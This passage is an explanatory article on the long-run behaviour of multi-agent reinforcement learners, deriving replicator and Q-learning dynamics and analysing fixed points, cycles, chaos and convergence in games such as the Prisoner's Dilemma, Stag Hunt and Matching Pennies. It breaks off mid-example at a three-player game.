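# How learning agents behave in the long run: fixed points, cycles, chaos and slowing down near tipping points

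## What does it mean for learning agents to have a long-run behaviour?

Multi-agent learning is the study of several decision-makers, or agents, that adjust their behaviour by trial and error while they interact. Agents may be trading programs, robots, neural networks or simple models of people. Each agent has a policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it picks its actions. The policies of all the agents at one moment form the joint policy, and the rule that turns one joint policy into the next is called the learning dynamics. Applying this rule repeatedly produces a path of joint policies. The long-run behaviour is what the path does after the early adjustments have died away. It may settle at one joint policy, repeat a cycle, or keep changing without ever repeating itself.

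Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics for describing such paths, developed through the study of how planets and fluids move. It applies equally well to a list of probabilities that changes over time.

### Games and equilibria

A game consists of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. Much of the research in this field uses three small games. Each cell in the table gives the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

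| Game | Action A / action B | Both A | First A, second B | First B, second A | Both B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperate / defect | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Matching Pennies | heads / tails | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Stag Hunt | stag / hare | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent scores more by defecting whatever its partner does (5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects), yet two defectors get 1 each while two cooperators get 3 each. In Matching Pennies, the first agent wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ, so one agent's gain is always the other's loss. The Stag Hunt comes from a story by Rousseau. In the version given in *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001), a hunter can catch a hare alone and get 3, while a stag is worth 4 to each hunter but takes two to catch. A hunter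 who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt either should choose the hare, since hunting stag then yields only 2 on average.

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy at which no agent can raise its own expected payoff by changing its policy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one, if agents may randomise. The Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one, in which both agents defect. Matching Pennies has none in which both agents choose a face with certainty, because one of them would always gain by switching. In its only equilibrium, both choose heads with probability 1/2. The Stag Hunt has three: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability 3/4. Against a partner who hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p and hunting hare has a payoff of 3, so the two are equal at p = 3/4.

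Repeating a Prisoner's Dilemma can turn it into a Stag Hunt. Skyrms considers a case in which another round follows with probability 0.6 and agents have only two strategies. A constant defector always defects, while a conditional cooperator cooperates until its partner defects and then always defects. With the payoffs in the table, two conditional cooperators get a total of 7.5 each. An agent that switched to constant defection would get 6.5, so neither gains by switching. Two constant defectors get 2.5 each, and an agent that switched to conditional cooperation would get 1.5, so again neither gains by switching. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, and whether agents cooperate depends largely on which one they reach.

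A stochastic game adds an environment that can change. The environment has several states, and the agents' actions in each one determine both their payoffs and the odds of moving to any other state. *Learning dynamics* (Barfuss, 2024), a course chapter from the University of Bonn, gives an example with two states. In the prosperous state, two agents face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and defection risks a collapse into a degraded state. The environment then takes 100 steps on average to recover, whatever the agents do.

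### One learner

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which an agent improves its policy from the rewards it receives, without knowing the rules of the game in advance. A common version keeps an action value Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which is an estimate of the total reward that follows from taking that action there. After acting, receiving a reward r and arriving in a new state s′, the agent nudges its estimate:

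Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here V(s′) is the agent's current estimate of what the new state is worth. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. With α = 0.1, an estimate of 2 and a target of 3, the new estimate is 2.1. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now.

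The agent then has to turn values into choices. Always taking the action that looks best would leave the others untried, so many methods use a softmax rule, which picks action a with probability

exp(Q(s, a) / T) / Σ exp(Q(s, b) / T), summing over all actions b.

The temperature T controls how random the choice is. Suppose a learner plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a partner who always cooperates, and cares only about the immediate payoff. Its values settle at 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. At T = 1 it then defects 88% of the time, at T = 10 only 55%, and at T = 0.2 practically always. (Many authors write 1/T instead and call it the intensity of choice.)

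A single learner of this kind has a fixed set of values to converge to. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the standard argument. Updating all the estimated state values by looking one step ahead, using the true averages and the best available action, multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, fifty such updates remove more than 99% of the error. This holds for any starting estimates, so they all converge to the same values. A real learner sees noisy samples instead of true averages, so it also has to try every action often enough and reduce its learning rate over time, but the values it is trying to reach don't change as it learns.

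### Two learners

Garrido-Merchán also proves exactly when the argument carries over to games. If all the other agents hold their policies fixed, their choices become part of the environment's probabilities, and the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem with a fixed answer. If the others are also learning, those probabilities change over time and the proof's premise no longer holds.

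In the Stag Hunt, an agent's best action can change as its partner learns. If the partner hunts stag 90% of the time, hunting stag is worth 3.6 and is the right choice. If the partner does so only 60% of the time, hunting stag is worth 2.4 and hare is the right choice. An agent that responds by hunting hare more often lowers the value of stag to its partner, which gives the partner a reason to hunt stag even less. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the values of the actions also change as the partner learns, but defecting always remains the better action.

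The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this the moving-target problem. It points out that a learner cannot average the movement away over time, as it could random noise, because the movement comes from the other agents' own learning and has a structure. Learning can still succeed without the proof. An earlier survey, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), notes that agents that ignore the problem often do well enough in practice. However, we have no general reason to expect them to.

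### A point moving in a square

In a one-state game with two agents and two actions each, the joint policy consists of two numbers, each agent's probability of cooperating (or hunting stag, or showing heads). With one number on each axis, the joint policy is a point in a square, and learning moves that point.

The replicator dynamics is a very simple learning rule that leaves out chance. Each action's probability grows when its expected payoff is above the agent's current average payoff and shrinks when it is below, at a percentage rate equal to the difference. Biologists first used this rule to model competing types in a population.

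A fixed point is a joint policy that learning leaves unchanged, and it is stable if nearby policies return to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the corner where both agents defect is a stable fixed point. The corner where both are certain to cooperate is also a fixed point, because learning changes each probability by a percentage of its current value, which leaves a probability of zero at zero. But it is unstable, because if either agent has even a slight probability of defecting, that probability increases. So a fixed point of learning is not always a Nash equilibrium.

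The Stag Hunt has two stable corners, all-stag and all-hare. Each has a basin of attraction, the set of starting policies from which learning reaches it. The equilibrium where each agent hunts stag with probability 3/4 is a saddle, a fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along others. If both agents start a little above 3/4, they climb to all-stag, and if both start a little below, they fall to all-hare. Only finely balanced starts, with one agent above 3/4 and the other below, lead to the saddle. They form the separatrix, the boundary between the two basins, which here is a curve joining the two corners where one agent hunts stag and the other hare. The curve bulges towards all-stag, and the basin of all-hare takes up about 84% of the square of possible policies.

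A small change in the agents' starting probabilities can move them across a separatrix. In Barfuss's two-state game, suppose one agent starts out cooperating with probability 0.95 in the prosperous state. Both agents end up defecting in that state if the other starts at 0.1896, but cooperating if it starts at 0.1898.

In Matching Pennies, by contrast, the agents chase each other. When the second agent leans towards heads, the first moves towards heads to match it. The second then moves towards tails, the first follows, and the chase starts again from the other side. Under the replicator dynamics, the point travels round the centre of the square on a closed orbit, which is one of a continuous family of loops. The starting point decides which loop it follows, just as a frictionless pendulum keeps the size of swing it starts with. A disturbance moves the learners permanently to another loop.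 A limit cycle is different because it is an isolated loop that nearby paths approach, so the effect of a small disturbance wears off. A clock's pendulum has a limit cycle, because the mechanism returns it to its usual swing after a small push.

Two separate pairs of Matching Pennies players have a joint policy of four numbers. If one pair takes √2 times as long as the other to complete a cycle, the four numbers never all return exactly to their starting values at once, though they come arbitrarily close. This is called quasi-periodic motion, which combines several cycles whose periods have no common multiple. It is still orderly, and small differences at the start do not grow exponentially.

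Chaos is bounded, non-repeating motion in which tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, at an average rate called the Lyapunov exponent. A simple example is doubling a number between 0 and 1, dropping any whole part, and repeating. Two starting numbers that differ by a millionth are about half a unit apart after 19 doublings, and from then on knowing one is no use for predicting the other.

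Smooth motion in a square cannot be chaotic, because paths cannot cross. This follows from the Poincaré-Bendixson theorem, which Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) recall in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. In two dimensions, a path ends up at a fixed point or in a cycle, where a ring of fixed points connected by paths also counts as a cycle. Chaos becomes possible in three or more dimensions, and adding a third agent or a third action is enough to reach them. The theorem covers only continuous motion. Learning in large jumps can be chaotic even with a single number, as the doubling example shows.

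All of these long-run behaviours depend on parameters such as the temperature or the discount factor. A bifurcation is a change in their number, kind or stability as a parameter passes a threshold. For example, suppose the Stag Hunt players use softmax choice and their action values are accurate. At temperature T = 0.2, there is a stable fixed point at which each player hunts stag about 99% of the time. As T rises, this fixed point and the saddle move towards each other, and near T = 0.28 they meet and vanish. Just above that temperature, the only fixed point left is the one close to all-hare, and two agents who had been hunting stag reliably will drift there.

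### What a list of equilibria leaves out

For most of the field's history, game theorists used the Nash equilibrium to predict what players will do. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) reports a common defence of this practice, that "the players will eventually get there." Under the replicator dynamics, players in Matching Pennies never reach the equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt they do reach one, but a list of the game's three equilibria doesn't show that learners leave one of them at the slightest push, or that most starting points lead to the worse of the other two. Garrido-Merchán explains that an equilibrium is a condition of consistency, a joint policy at which no player has a reason to move, and that it doesn't imply that players will reach it.

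Other learning rules do better in particular games. Economists have known since Lloyd Shapley's 1964 work that learning can fail to converge, as *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) recounts, and they and others have proposed dozens of rules. But according to Biggar and colleagues, no known rule whose individual steps are practical to compute reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point.

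This matters in practice because people increasingly run learning systems alongside one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that a system that works as intended when tested alone may still contribute to serious harm in a network. It gives flash crashes, in which market prices suddenly collapse, as an example of how networks fail. Even a developer who watches the whole group can misread its behaviour. In Garrido-Merchán's simulation of the replicator dynamics in rock-paper-scissors, the probabilities of the three moves keep circling for as long as the program runs. The average payoff is zero throughout, so a chart of rewards shows the same flat line as it would if learning had finished.

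## How is a learning algorithm turned into equations?

A learning algorithm adjusts a policy after each reward, and rewards depend partly on chance, so two runs from the same starting point will usually differ. The replicator dynamics are equations that give only one path from each starting point. Researchers derive these equations from the algorithm by averaging out the chance in the rewards. They either make each learning step very small, so that a noticeable change takes many steps, or base each step on a very large number of interactions.

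### Cross learning and the replicator equation

John Cross proposed one of the simplest learning rules in 1973. An agent that follows it keeps no action values. It picks an action from its policy, receives a reward r between 0 and 1, and shifts its policy towards the action it picked. If that was action a, the new probabilities are

x(a) ← x(a) + α r [1 − x(a)]

x(b) ← x(b) − α r x(b), for every other action b.

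Any reward above zero makes the chosen action more likely, even if another action would have earned a larger reward. Worse actions become less likely over time only because better ones gain more probability each time the agent tries them.

Suppose two such agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs divided by 5 to fit the scale, and each cooperates with probability 0.5. Leaving out the factor α, an agent's probability of cooperating rises by 0.3 if both cooperate and stays the same if it cooperates alone. It falls by 0.5 if the agent defects alone and by 0.1 if both defect. The four outcomes are equally likely, so on average the probability falls by 0.075.

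The same sum works for any game. Write r(a) for the average reward of action a against the other agents' current policies, and r̄ for the agent's average reward over all its actions. Action a gains α r(a)[1 − x(a)] when the agent picks it, which happens with probability x(a), and loses α r(b) x(a) when the agent picks some other action b. Adding these up gives an average change of α x(a)[r(a) − r̄]. If each step counts as a time of length α, the rate of change is

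dx(a)/dt = x(a) [r(a) − r̄]

This is the replicator equation, the replicator dynamics in symbols.

The randomness fades as α shrinks because each unit of time contains more interactions, and their random parts mostly cancel. At α = 0.001, one unit of time contains 1,000 interactions. In the example, their average steps add up to a fall of about 0.07, while the random parts leave a spread of about 0.01 between runs. Making α a hundred times smaller makes the spread ten times smaller. Börgers and Sarin proved in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (1997) that the learning path converges to the replicator path as α goes to zero, so an equation from biology also describes learning in small steps. For their survey of later work, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (2015), Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues simulated pairs of Cross learners at α = 0.001 in the Prisoner's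 Dilemma, a Stag Hunt and Matching Pennies. The learners closely followed the replicator paths in all three games.

As Garrido-Merchán states the theorem, the convergence holds over any fixed, finite stretch of time, so it doesn't show where agents with a small but fixed α end up if they keep learning forever. In Matching Pennies, for instance, random errors can keep moving the agents from one closed orbit to another.

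### Selection and forgetting

Q-learners store action values and choose by softmax, so the derivation needs two steps. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) gives a short version for games with one state. When α is small, each value moves steadily towards the action's current average reward:

dQ(a)/dt = α [r(a) − Q(a)]

Under softmax, an action becomes more likely when its value rises faster than the average value does:

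dx(a)/dt = (x(a)/T) [dQ(a)/dt − Σ x(b) dQ(b)/dt], summing over all actions b.

Putting the first equation into the second leaves the values Q(a) in the result. But softmax also works backwards. If we know the probabilities, then Q(a) = T ln x(a) + c, where c is the same for every action and cancels out. What remains is an equation for the probabilities alone:

dx(a)/dt = (α/T) x(a) [r(a) − r̄] − α x(a) [ln x(a) − Σ x(b) ln x(b)]

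Two papers derived this equation independently: *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2002) and *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems* (Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts, 2003). The first part, the selection term, is the replicator equation running at speed α/T, and it favours actions with above-average rewards. The second part, the forgetting term, lowers high probabilities and raises low ones, regardless of rewards. Tuyls and colleagues compared it to mutation in biology. In Sato and Crutchfield's model, it arises because agents add up past rewards while the old total fades. Without this memory decay, the forgetting term vanishes.

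With two actions, the equation is easier to read in log-odds. If x is the probability of cooperating, its log-odds are L = ln[x/(1 − x)], which is zero at x = 0.5 and negative below that. Then

dL/dt = (α/T) [r(C) − r(D)] − αL

where C is cooperation and D is defection. Forgetting pulls L back towards zero, and it pulls harder the further away L is. The two terms balance when L equals the payoff difference divided by T. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at T = 1, this happens when both agents cooperate about 23% of the time, although defecting always pays more. At T = 0.2 they cooperate less than 1% of the time.

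Forgetting also affects which long-run behaviours are possible. Sato and Crutchfield calculated how learning changes a patch of neighbouring policies. When the agents forget nothing, the patch may stretch and bend, but its area in log-odds (or its volume, with more actions) stays the same. When they forget, it shrinks at a constant rate. A stable fixed point or limit cycle draws in everything near it, shrinking any patch around it, so two agents that forget nothing can't have either one away from the edges of the square, though they can still have closed orbits.

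### Averaging over a batch

The equations so far cover games with a single state. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2019) includes stochastic games by averaging the other way. All agents keep their policies fixed for a batch of K interactions, then each agent averages its prediction errors for every action in every state and makes one update. A prediction error is the bracket in the Q-learning rule, the target minus the current estimate. As K goes to infinity, the sample averages approach the true averages and the update stops being random. The learning rate α doesn't have to be small, so the policies move in jumps, and the result is a rule that gives the next joint policy from the current one.

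The rule takes one line of algebra. If δ is the average prediction error, the new value is Q + αδ. Softmax needs exp[(Q + αδ)/T], which equals exp(Q/T) times exp(αδ/T), and exp(Q/T) is proportional to the old probability. So the new probability X′ of action a in state s is

X′(s, a) ∝ X(s, a) exp[α δ(s, a)/T]

where the sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1.

In this example, two agents play one step of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the original payoffs. Both cooperate with probability 0.5, T = 1, α = 0.1, and they care only about immediate payoffs. Cooperating has an average payoff of 1.5, and defecting has an average payoff of 3. Forgetting has no effect yet, because the two actions are equally likely. The prediction error for cooperating is therefore 1.5 lower than for defecting, and the log-odds of cooperating fall by 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. The probability of cooperating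 falls from 0.5 to about 0.463.

At the second step, selection lowers the log-odds by another 0.146 and forgetting raises them by 0.015, so the probability drops to 0.430. The steps keep shrinking until the probability reaches 23%, where the two terms balance.

These jumps follow the continuous equation closely only if they are small. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011) reports that the two versions behave much alike when the intensity of choice 1/T is low, but can differ considerably when it is high. In the example, lowering T to 0.01 would make the log-odds fall by 15 in the first update, taking the agents from even odds to almost certain defection. Barfuss and colleagues found that a high learning rate can also make agents overshoot a fixed point and circle around it.

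### States and future values

In a stochastic game, the average prediction error for Q-learning has three parts:

δ(s, a) = (1 − γ) R(s, a) + γ N(s, a) − T ln X(s, a)

R(s, a) is the average immediate reward and N(s, a) is the average value of the next state. The last term stands for the agent's current estimate and produces forgetting. The factor (1 − γ) is a convention that puts values on the same scale as rewards. Both R and N average over the other agents' current policies and the possible next states, so the other agents influence δ through the payoffs and the environment.

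Calculating N requires the value of each state under the current joint policy. That value is (1 − γ) times the average reward in that state, plus γ times the average value of the next state. A game with two states gives two such equations in two unknowns, which can be solved exactly. The idealised agents therefore use the correct values for the current joint policy, whereas a real learner would still be estimating them.

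Numbers close to those in Barfuss's two-state game illustrate the effect. In the prosperous state, two cooperators get 1 each per step. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 3 but creates a 10% chance of collapse. In the degraded state, each agent gets −5 per step, with a 1% chance of recovery. If both agents almost always cooperate and γ = 0.9, the prosperous state has a value of 1 and the degraded state about −4.5. Defecting then adds 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to δ through the immediate reward and subtracts 0.9 × 0.1 × 5.5, or about 0.5, through the risk of collapse, so selection favours cooperation. At γ = 0.5, the gain is 1 and the loss only 0.3, so selection favours defection. The switch occurs at γ of about 0.78.

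### Q-learning, SARSA and actor-critic learning

Three common learning methods, Q-learning, SARSA and actor-critic learning, lead to slightly different versions of δ. SARSA is a variant of Q-learning named for what each update uses: state, action, reward, next state and next action. In actor-critic learning, the actor keeps a preference for each action, and the critic estimates the value of each state.

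| Method | Value given to the next state | Forgetting term |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Value of the best action there | Yes |
| SARSA | Average over actions, weighted by the agent's policy | Yes |
| Actor-critic | Same as SARSA | No |

A Q-learner values the next state as if it will take the best action there. If it explores a lot, it will often take other actions, so it overestimates its future rewards. A SARSA learner takes its own exploration into account.

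The term is missing in actor-critic learning because of what the agent subtracts when it calculates its error. A Q-learner subtracts its estimate for the action it took. As that estimate rises, the error shrinks, and the estimate levels off when it matches the reward. An actor-critic learner subtracts the critic's value for the state, which is the same for every action in that state. Subtracting the same number from every action doesn't change the probabilities after rescaling, so the critic's value drops out of the equations. The actor's preference for a better action therefore keeps growing as long as that action is better. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, the log-odds of cooperating fall by more than 0.1 at every step, and the probability goes to zero instead of stopping at 23%.

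As a result, the temperature T has a different role in the actor-critic equations. It appears only in the ratio α/T, so it changes the size of the steps but not the direction of learning. If T goes to zero while α/T stays the same, the SARSA equations become the actor-critic ones.

Whether forgetting helps depends on the game. Barfuss and colleagues tried a two-state Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents do best by taking turns, each exploiting the other in one of the states, which earns them an average of 5 per step. From one starting point, the actor-critic learners reached exactly this arrangement. SARSA learners came close to 5 and Q-learners stayed clearly below it, because forgetting kept both from committing fully to this arrangement. But from another starting point, the actor-critic learners ended in complete defection.

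In a two-state version of Matching Pennies, one actor-critic learner got stuck earning nothing. It would have gained by switching, but its probability of switching had reached zero and could not grow again. The learning rule can't turn a positive probability into an exact zero, so the computer's rounding seems to have made the trap permanent. Without rounding, the learner would still have been stuck for a long time.

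Designers can restore the missing term by adding entropy regularisation, a reward for keeping choices random. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) derives equations for actor-critic learning with this reward, again by separating fast interaction from slow changes in policy.

### How closely real learners follow the equations

The derivation starts with agents that ignore one another. Even so, Barfuss (2021) points out in *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning* that, in the limit of an infinite batch, each agent learns as if it had a perfect model of the environment and of the others' current policies. It still has no model of how the others learn.

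To see how large a batch has to be in practice, Barfuss ran an algorithm with finite batches alongside the equations, for 100 policy updates and ten runs per setting. The algorithm chooses actions from one table of values, which stays fixed during a batch, and improves its estimates in a second table. In a game where two agents risk collapse if they don't cooperate, the equations predict that both will learn to cooperate. With a batch size of K = 50, the learners' policies for the prosperous state wandered in the middle of the range. With K = 500 the learners followed the predicted path well, and with K = 5,000 almost perfectly.

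The batch size needed also depends on the long-run behaviour. In two-state Matching Pennies, K = 2,500 was enough for a close match when the equations led to a fixed point, but a repeating cycle took K = 5,000. Learning corrects small errors near a stable fixed point, whereas on a cycle they can build up.

Errors in the average rewards and transition probabilities shrink in proportion to 1/√K, so making them ten times smaller takes a batch a hundred times larger. Errors in the estimated values shrink even more slowly. A run of 100 updates with a batch size of K = 5,000 needs half a million interactions, far more than most designers would want for such a small game. Calculating the equations takes much less time. In a one-agent task, Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, found it was about 100 times faster than simulating the batch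 learners.

Reusing old experience reduces the number of interactions a learner needs, but it can also make the learner deviate from the equations. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit* (Barfuss, 2020) tested a learner that replayed stored experiences and needed only 5,100 interactions for 100 updates. It followed the equations well when it was alone in its environment, but not when two learners played Matching Pennies. Barfuss attributes this to the replay leaving out the other agent's actions.

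Averaging over an infinite batch can also hide a reward that matters to a real learner. In one of Barfuss and Mann's tasks, an agent receives a reward for moving between two places and a penalty for staying put, but can't tell where it is. If it always chooses "left" during a batch, it gets at most one reward, then a penalty at every step. In an infinite batch, that single reward has no weight, so an agent with a low temperature switches forever between "always left" and "always right", earning about −1 per step under both.

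The equations also assume that the agent updates all its action values at once. An infinite batch ensures this, because every action with a positive probability comes up infinitely often. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the value of the action it has just taken, so if it cooperates 1% of the time, it revises its estimate for cooperation about once in 100 interactions. Bloembergen and colleagues describe frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which corrects for this by dividing each update by the probability of the action, so that rare actions get larger updates. Without this correction, cooperation may last for a longer or shorter time than the equations predict.

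Finally, the derivation assumes that agents keep their values in a table with a separate entry for each action in each state, so changing one entry doesn't change the others. When a neural network stores the values, training it on one situation also changes its estimates for others, and the equations don't account for that. Barfuss notes that deep Q-networks, a widely used neural-network method, resemble the batch algorithm in that they also learn from batches of stored experience and keep two sets of values. But the tables, and the equations derived from them, don't scale to the complex environments for which people use neural networks.

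## When do learners settle down, and could any learning rule always do so?

Once we have equations for learning, we can set every rate of change to zero and solve for the joint policies where learners could come to rest. We can then calculate whether they would return there after a small disturbance.

### The test for a stable fixed point

Very close to a fixed point, the rates of change are almost exactly proportional to the deviations from it, so a table of numbers called the Jacobian matrix can replace the full equations. The matrix has a row and a column for each variable, and each entry gives the change in the row variable's rate per unit increase in the column variable, for small increases.

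Some patterns of deviation keep their shape and only grow or shrink, in proportion to e^(λt), where λ is an eigenvalue of the matrix. If all the eigenvalues are negative, every small deviation dies away and the fixed point is stable. One positive eigenvalue makes it unstable, and a mixture of signs makes it a saddle. Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, p ± qi. The path then spirals, inwards if p is negative and outwards if p is positive. If p is zero, as at the centre of the closed orbits in Matching Pennies, the eigenvalues don't determine whether the fixed point is stable.

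Take softmax Q-learning in the Prisoner's Dilemma at T = 1. Defecting pays 1 + x more than cooperating, where x is the partner's probability of cooperating, so the log-odds of cooperating follow

dL₁/dt = −α(1 + x₂) − αL₁

dL₂/dt = −α(1 + x₁) − αL₂

Both rates are zero when each agent cooperates with probability 0.227. At that point, a small rise in an agent's log-odds raises its probability by 0.227 × 0.773 = 0.175 times as much. The Jacobian is therefore:

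| | Per unit of L₁ | Per unit of L₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of L₁ | −α | −0.175α |
| Rate of change of L₂ | −0.175α | −α |

If both agents deviate from the fixed point by the same amount in the same direction, the deviation shrinks at rate α + 0.175α, so one eigenvalue is about −1.18α. The other eigenvalue, for deviations in opposite directions, is about −0.82α. Both are negative, so the fixed point is stable. Shared deviations shrink faster because an agent that cooperates too much makes defection more profitable for its partner.

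When learning proceeds in steps, each update multiplies a deviation from the fixed point by 1 + λ, so stability requires |1 + λ| < 1. With α = 0.1, the two factors are 0.88 and 0.92. In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) applied this test to the batch equations and found the fixed point stable at every temperature.

The continuous and discrete versions of the test can give different results. In Matching Pennies with T = 0.1 and α = 0.1, the eigenvalues at the centre are −0.1 ± 0.5i, so continuous learning spirals inwards. When learning happens in discrete steps, the factors are 0.9 ± 0.5i, with an absolute value of about 1.03, so the learners spiral outwards by about 3% per update.

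The test must also include everything the learners store. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the value of the action it has just taken, so describing two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma takes four action values instead of two probabilities. Goll and colleagues found that such learners have the same fixed point in policy, but at T = 1 and α = 0.01 that point is stable only for discount factors below about 0.75.

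The test is simpler at a corner of the square. Under the replicator dynamics, an action with almost no probability grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its payoff minus the payoff of the action in use. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this rate is 0 − 1 = −1 for cooperation when both agents defect, and 5 − 3 = 2 for defection when both cooperate. *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games* (Geng, Barfuss and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for actor-critic learners without entropy regularisation. If every agent is certain of its action in every state, the joint policy is stable exactly when each chosen action has a higher long-run value than any alternative.

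### Quantal response equilibrium

The fixed point at 0.227 is not a Nash equilibrium, because either agent would earn 0.28 more per round by always defecting. It is a quantal response equilibrium, a joint policy at which each agent's probabilities are the softmax of its expected payoffs, given the other agents' policies. As T approaches zero, quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria. Goll and colleagues note that people's decisions in experiments sometimes come close to quantal response equilibria.

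A quantal response equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of a different game. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) adds to each agent's payoff T times the entropy of its policy, −Σ x(a) ln x(a), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Softmax Q-learning in the original game is the same as the replicator dynamics in this altered game, so theorems about one can help with the other. With n actions, the entropy bonus is at most T ln n, which also limits what an agent could gain in the original game by leaving a quantal response equilibrium.

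### Games in which learners always settle

In a potential game, a single function Φ of the joint policy changes by the same amount as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its policy. The Prisoner's Dilemma is an example, with Φ equal to 0 if both agents cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both do.

The replicator dynamics makes actions with above-average payoffs more likely, so Φ rises, at a rate equal to the sum over agents of the variance in payoff across each agent's actions. A path along which Φ always rises can't return to where it started, so cycles and chaos are impossible and the learners end up at fixed points. A function like Φ, which always changes in one direction until learning stops, is called a Lyapunov function, though it is often defined with the opposite sign so that it falls. For softmax Q-learning, Φ plus T times the sum of the agents' entropies is a Lyapunov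 function at any temperature T.

Convergence doesn't imply a good outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Φ is highest at mutual defection. The Stag Hunt is also a potential game, with Φ equal to 0 at all-hare, −2 at all-stag and −3 when the hunters choose differently. All-hare and all-stag are both stable corners and peaks of Φ, but all-hare is the higher peak even though it gives the hunters a lower payoff.

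When two agents have two actions each, exploration alone is enough to make them settle down, whatever the payoffs. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011) show this in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*. Forgetting shrinks the area of every patch of policies, measured in log-odds. If learners could follow a closed loop, the patch inside it would have to keep its area, because paths can't cross the loop. Closed loops are therefore impossible, and in two dimensions learners can then only settle at fixed points. Kianercy and Galstyan believe that an earlier study reporting limit cycles had mistaken slow convergence for cycling.

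Their proof covers continuous learning and doesn't establish how many fixed points there are. Coordination games such as the Stag Hunt can have three at low temperatures. Some games with only one Nash equilibrium can also have extra fixed points, but only if the agents explore at different rates and the temperature is within a limited range.

With more agents or actions, a patch can shrink in volume while stretching in one direction, so the argument no longer excludes complicated motion. Czechowski and Piliouras (2022) showed in *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* that chaos can still be ruled out for the replicator dynamics and related rules in some larger groups. If every agent has two actions and at most one other agent affects its payoffs, a connected group of any size can cycle but can't be chaotic.

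### How much exploration is enough?

Hussain and colleagues proved that enough exploration makes Q-learners settle in any game. Let δ be the largest change in the payoff of any action that one other agent can cause by switching its own action. With N agents, continuous Q-learning converges to a unique quantal response equilibrium from every starting point if every agent's temperature satisfies

T > δ(N − 1)

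The proof shows that, above this threshold, the game with the entropy bonus has one equilibrium, and that a measure of distance from it falls along every learning path. The Jacobian suggests that agents settle because forgetting outweighs their influence on one another. Forgetting pulls each agent's log-odds back at rate α. When each agent has two actions and T exceeds the threshold, the combined influence of the other agents is less than half as strong as this pull.

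In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoff of defecting falls from 5 to 1 when a partner switches from cooperating to defecting, so δ = 4 and the condition is T > 4. At T = 4 both agents cooperate 41% of the time, and each could gain 0.58 per round by always defecting. This is far from Nash equilibrium, and such a high temperature is unnecessary in this game because two-action learners settle at any positive temperature. The condition is sufficient but often far from necessary.

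The amount of exploration needed can become very high in large groups. If 100 agents stand in a ring and each plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with its two neighbours, the condition requires T > 396. At that level, everyone cooperates 49.8% of the time and learning has almost no effect on behaviour. Later simulations in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) showed that the exploration needed depends on the structure of the network rather than on the number of agents.

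Exploration also affects payoffs. Hussain and colleagues give examples in which the agents' total payoff falls as exploration pushes them towards equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, exploration raises the total payoff because random choices include some cooperation. At T = 4, each agent earns about 2.07 per round, compared with 1 when both defect.

### Rules that ignore the other agents' payoffs

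All the learning rules so far are uncoupled, meaning that an agent's adjustment may depend on its own payoffs and everyone's current policies, but not on the other agents' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no uncoupled rule of a broad kind converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. Their theorem covers smooth, deterministic, continuous-time rules that depend only on the current joint policy. It requires the equilibrium to pass the eigenvalue test, with every real part negative, but doesn't assume that agents try to raise their payoffs.

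One of their proofs uses a three-player game from James Jordan. Each player has two actions and earns 1 by choosing differently from the next player, where player 1 comes after player 3. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each action with probability 1/2.

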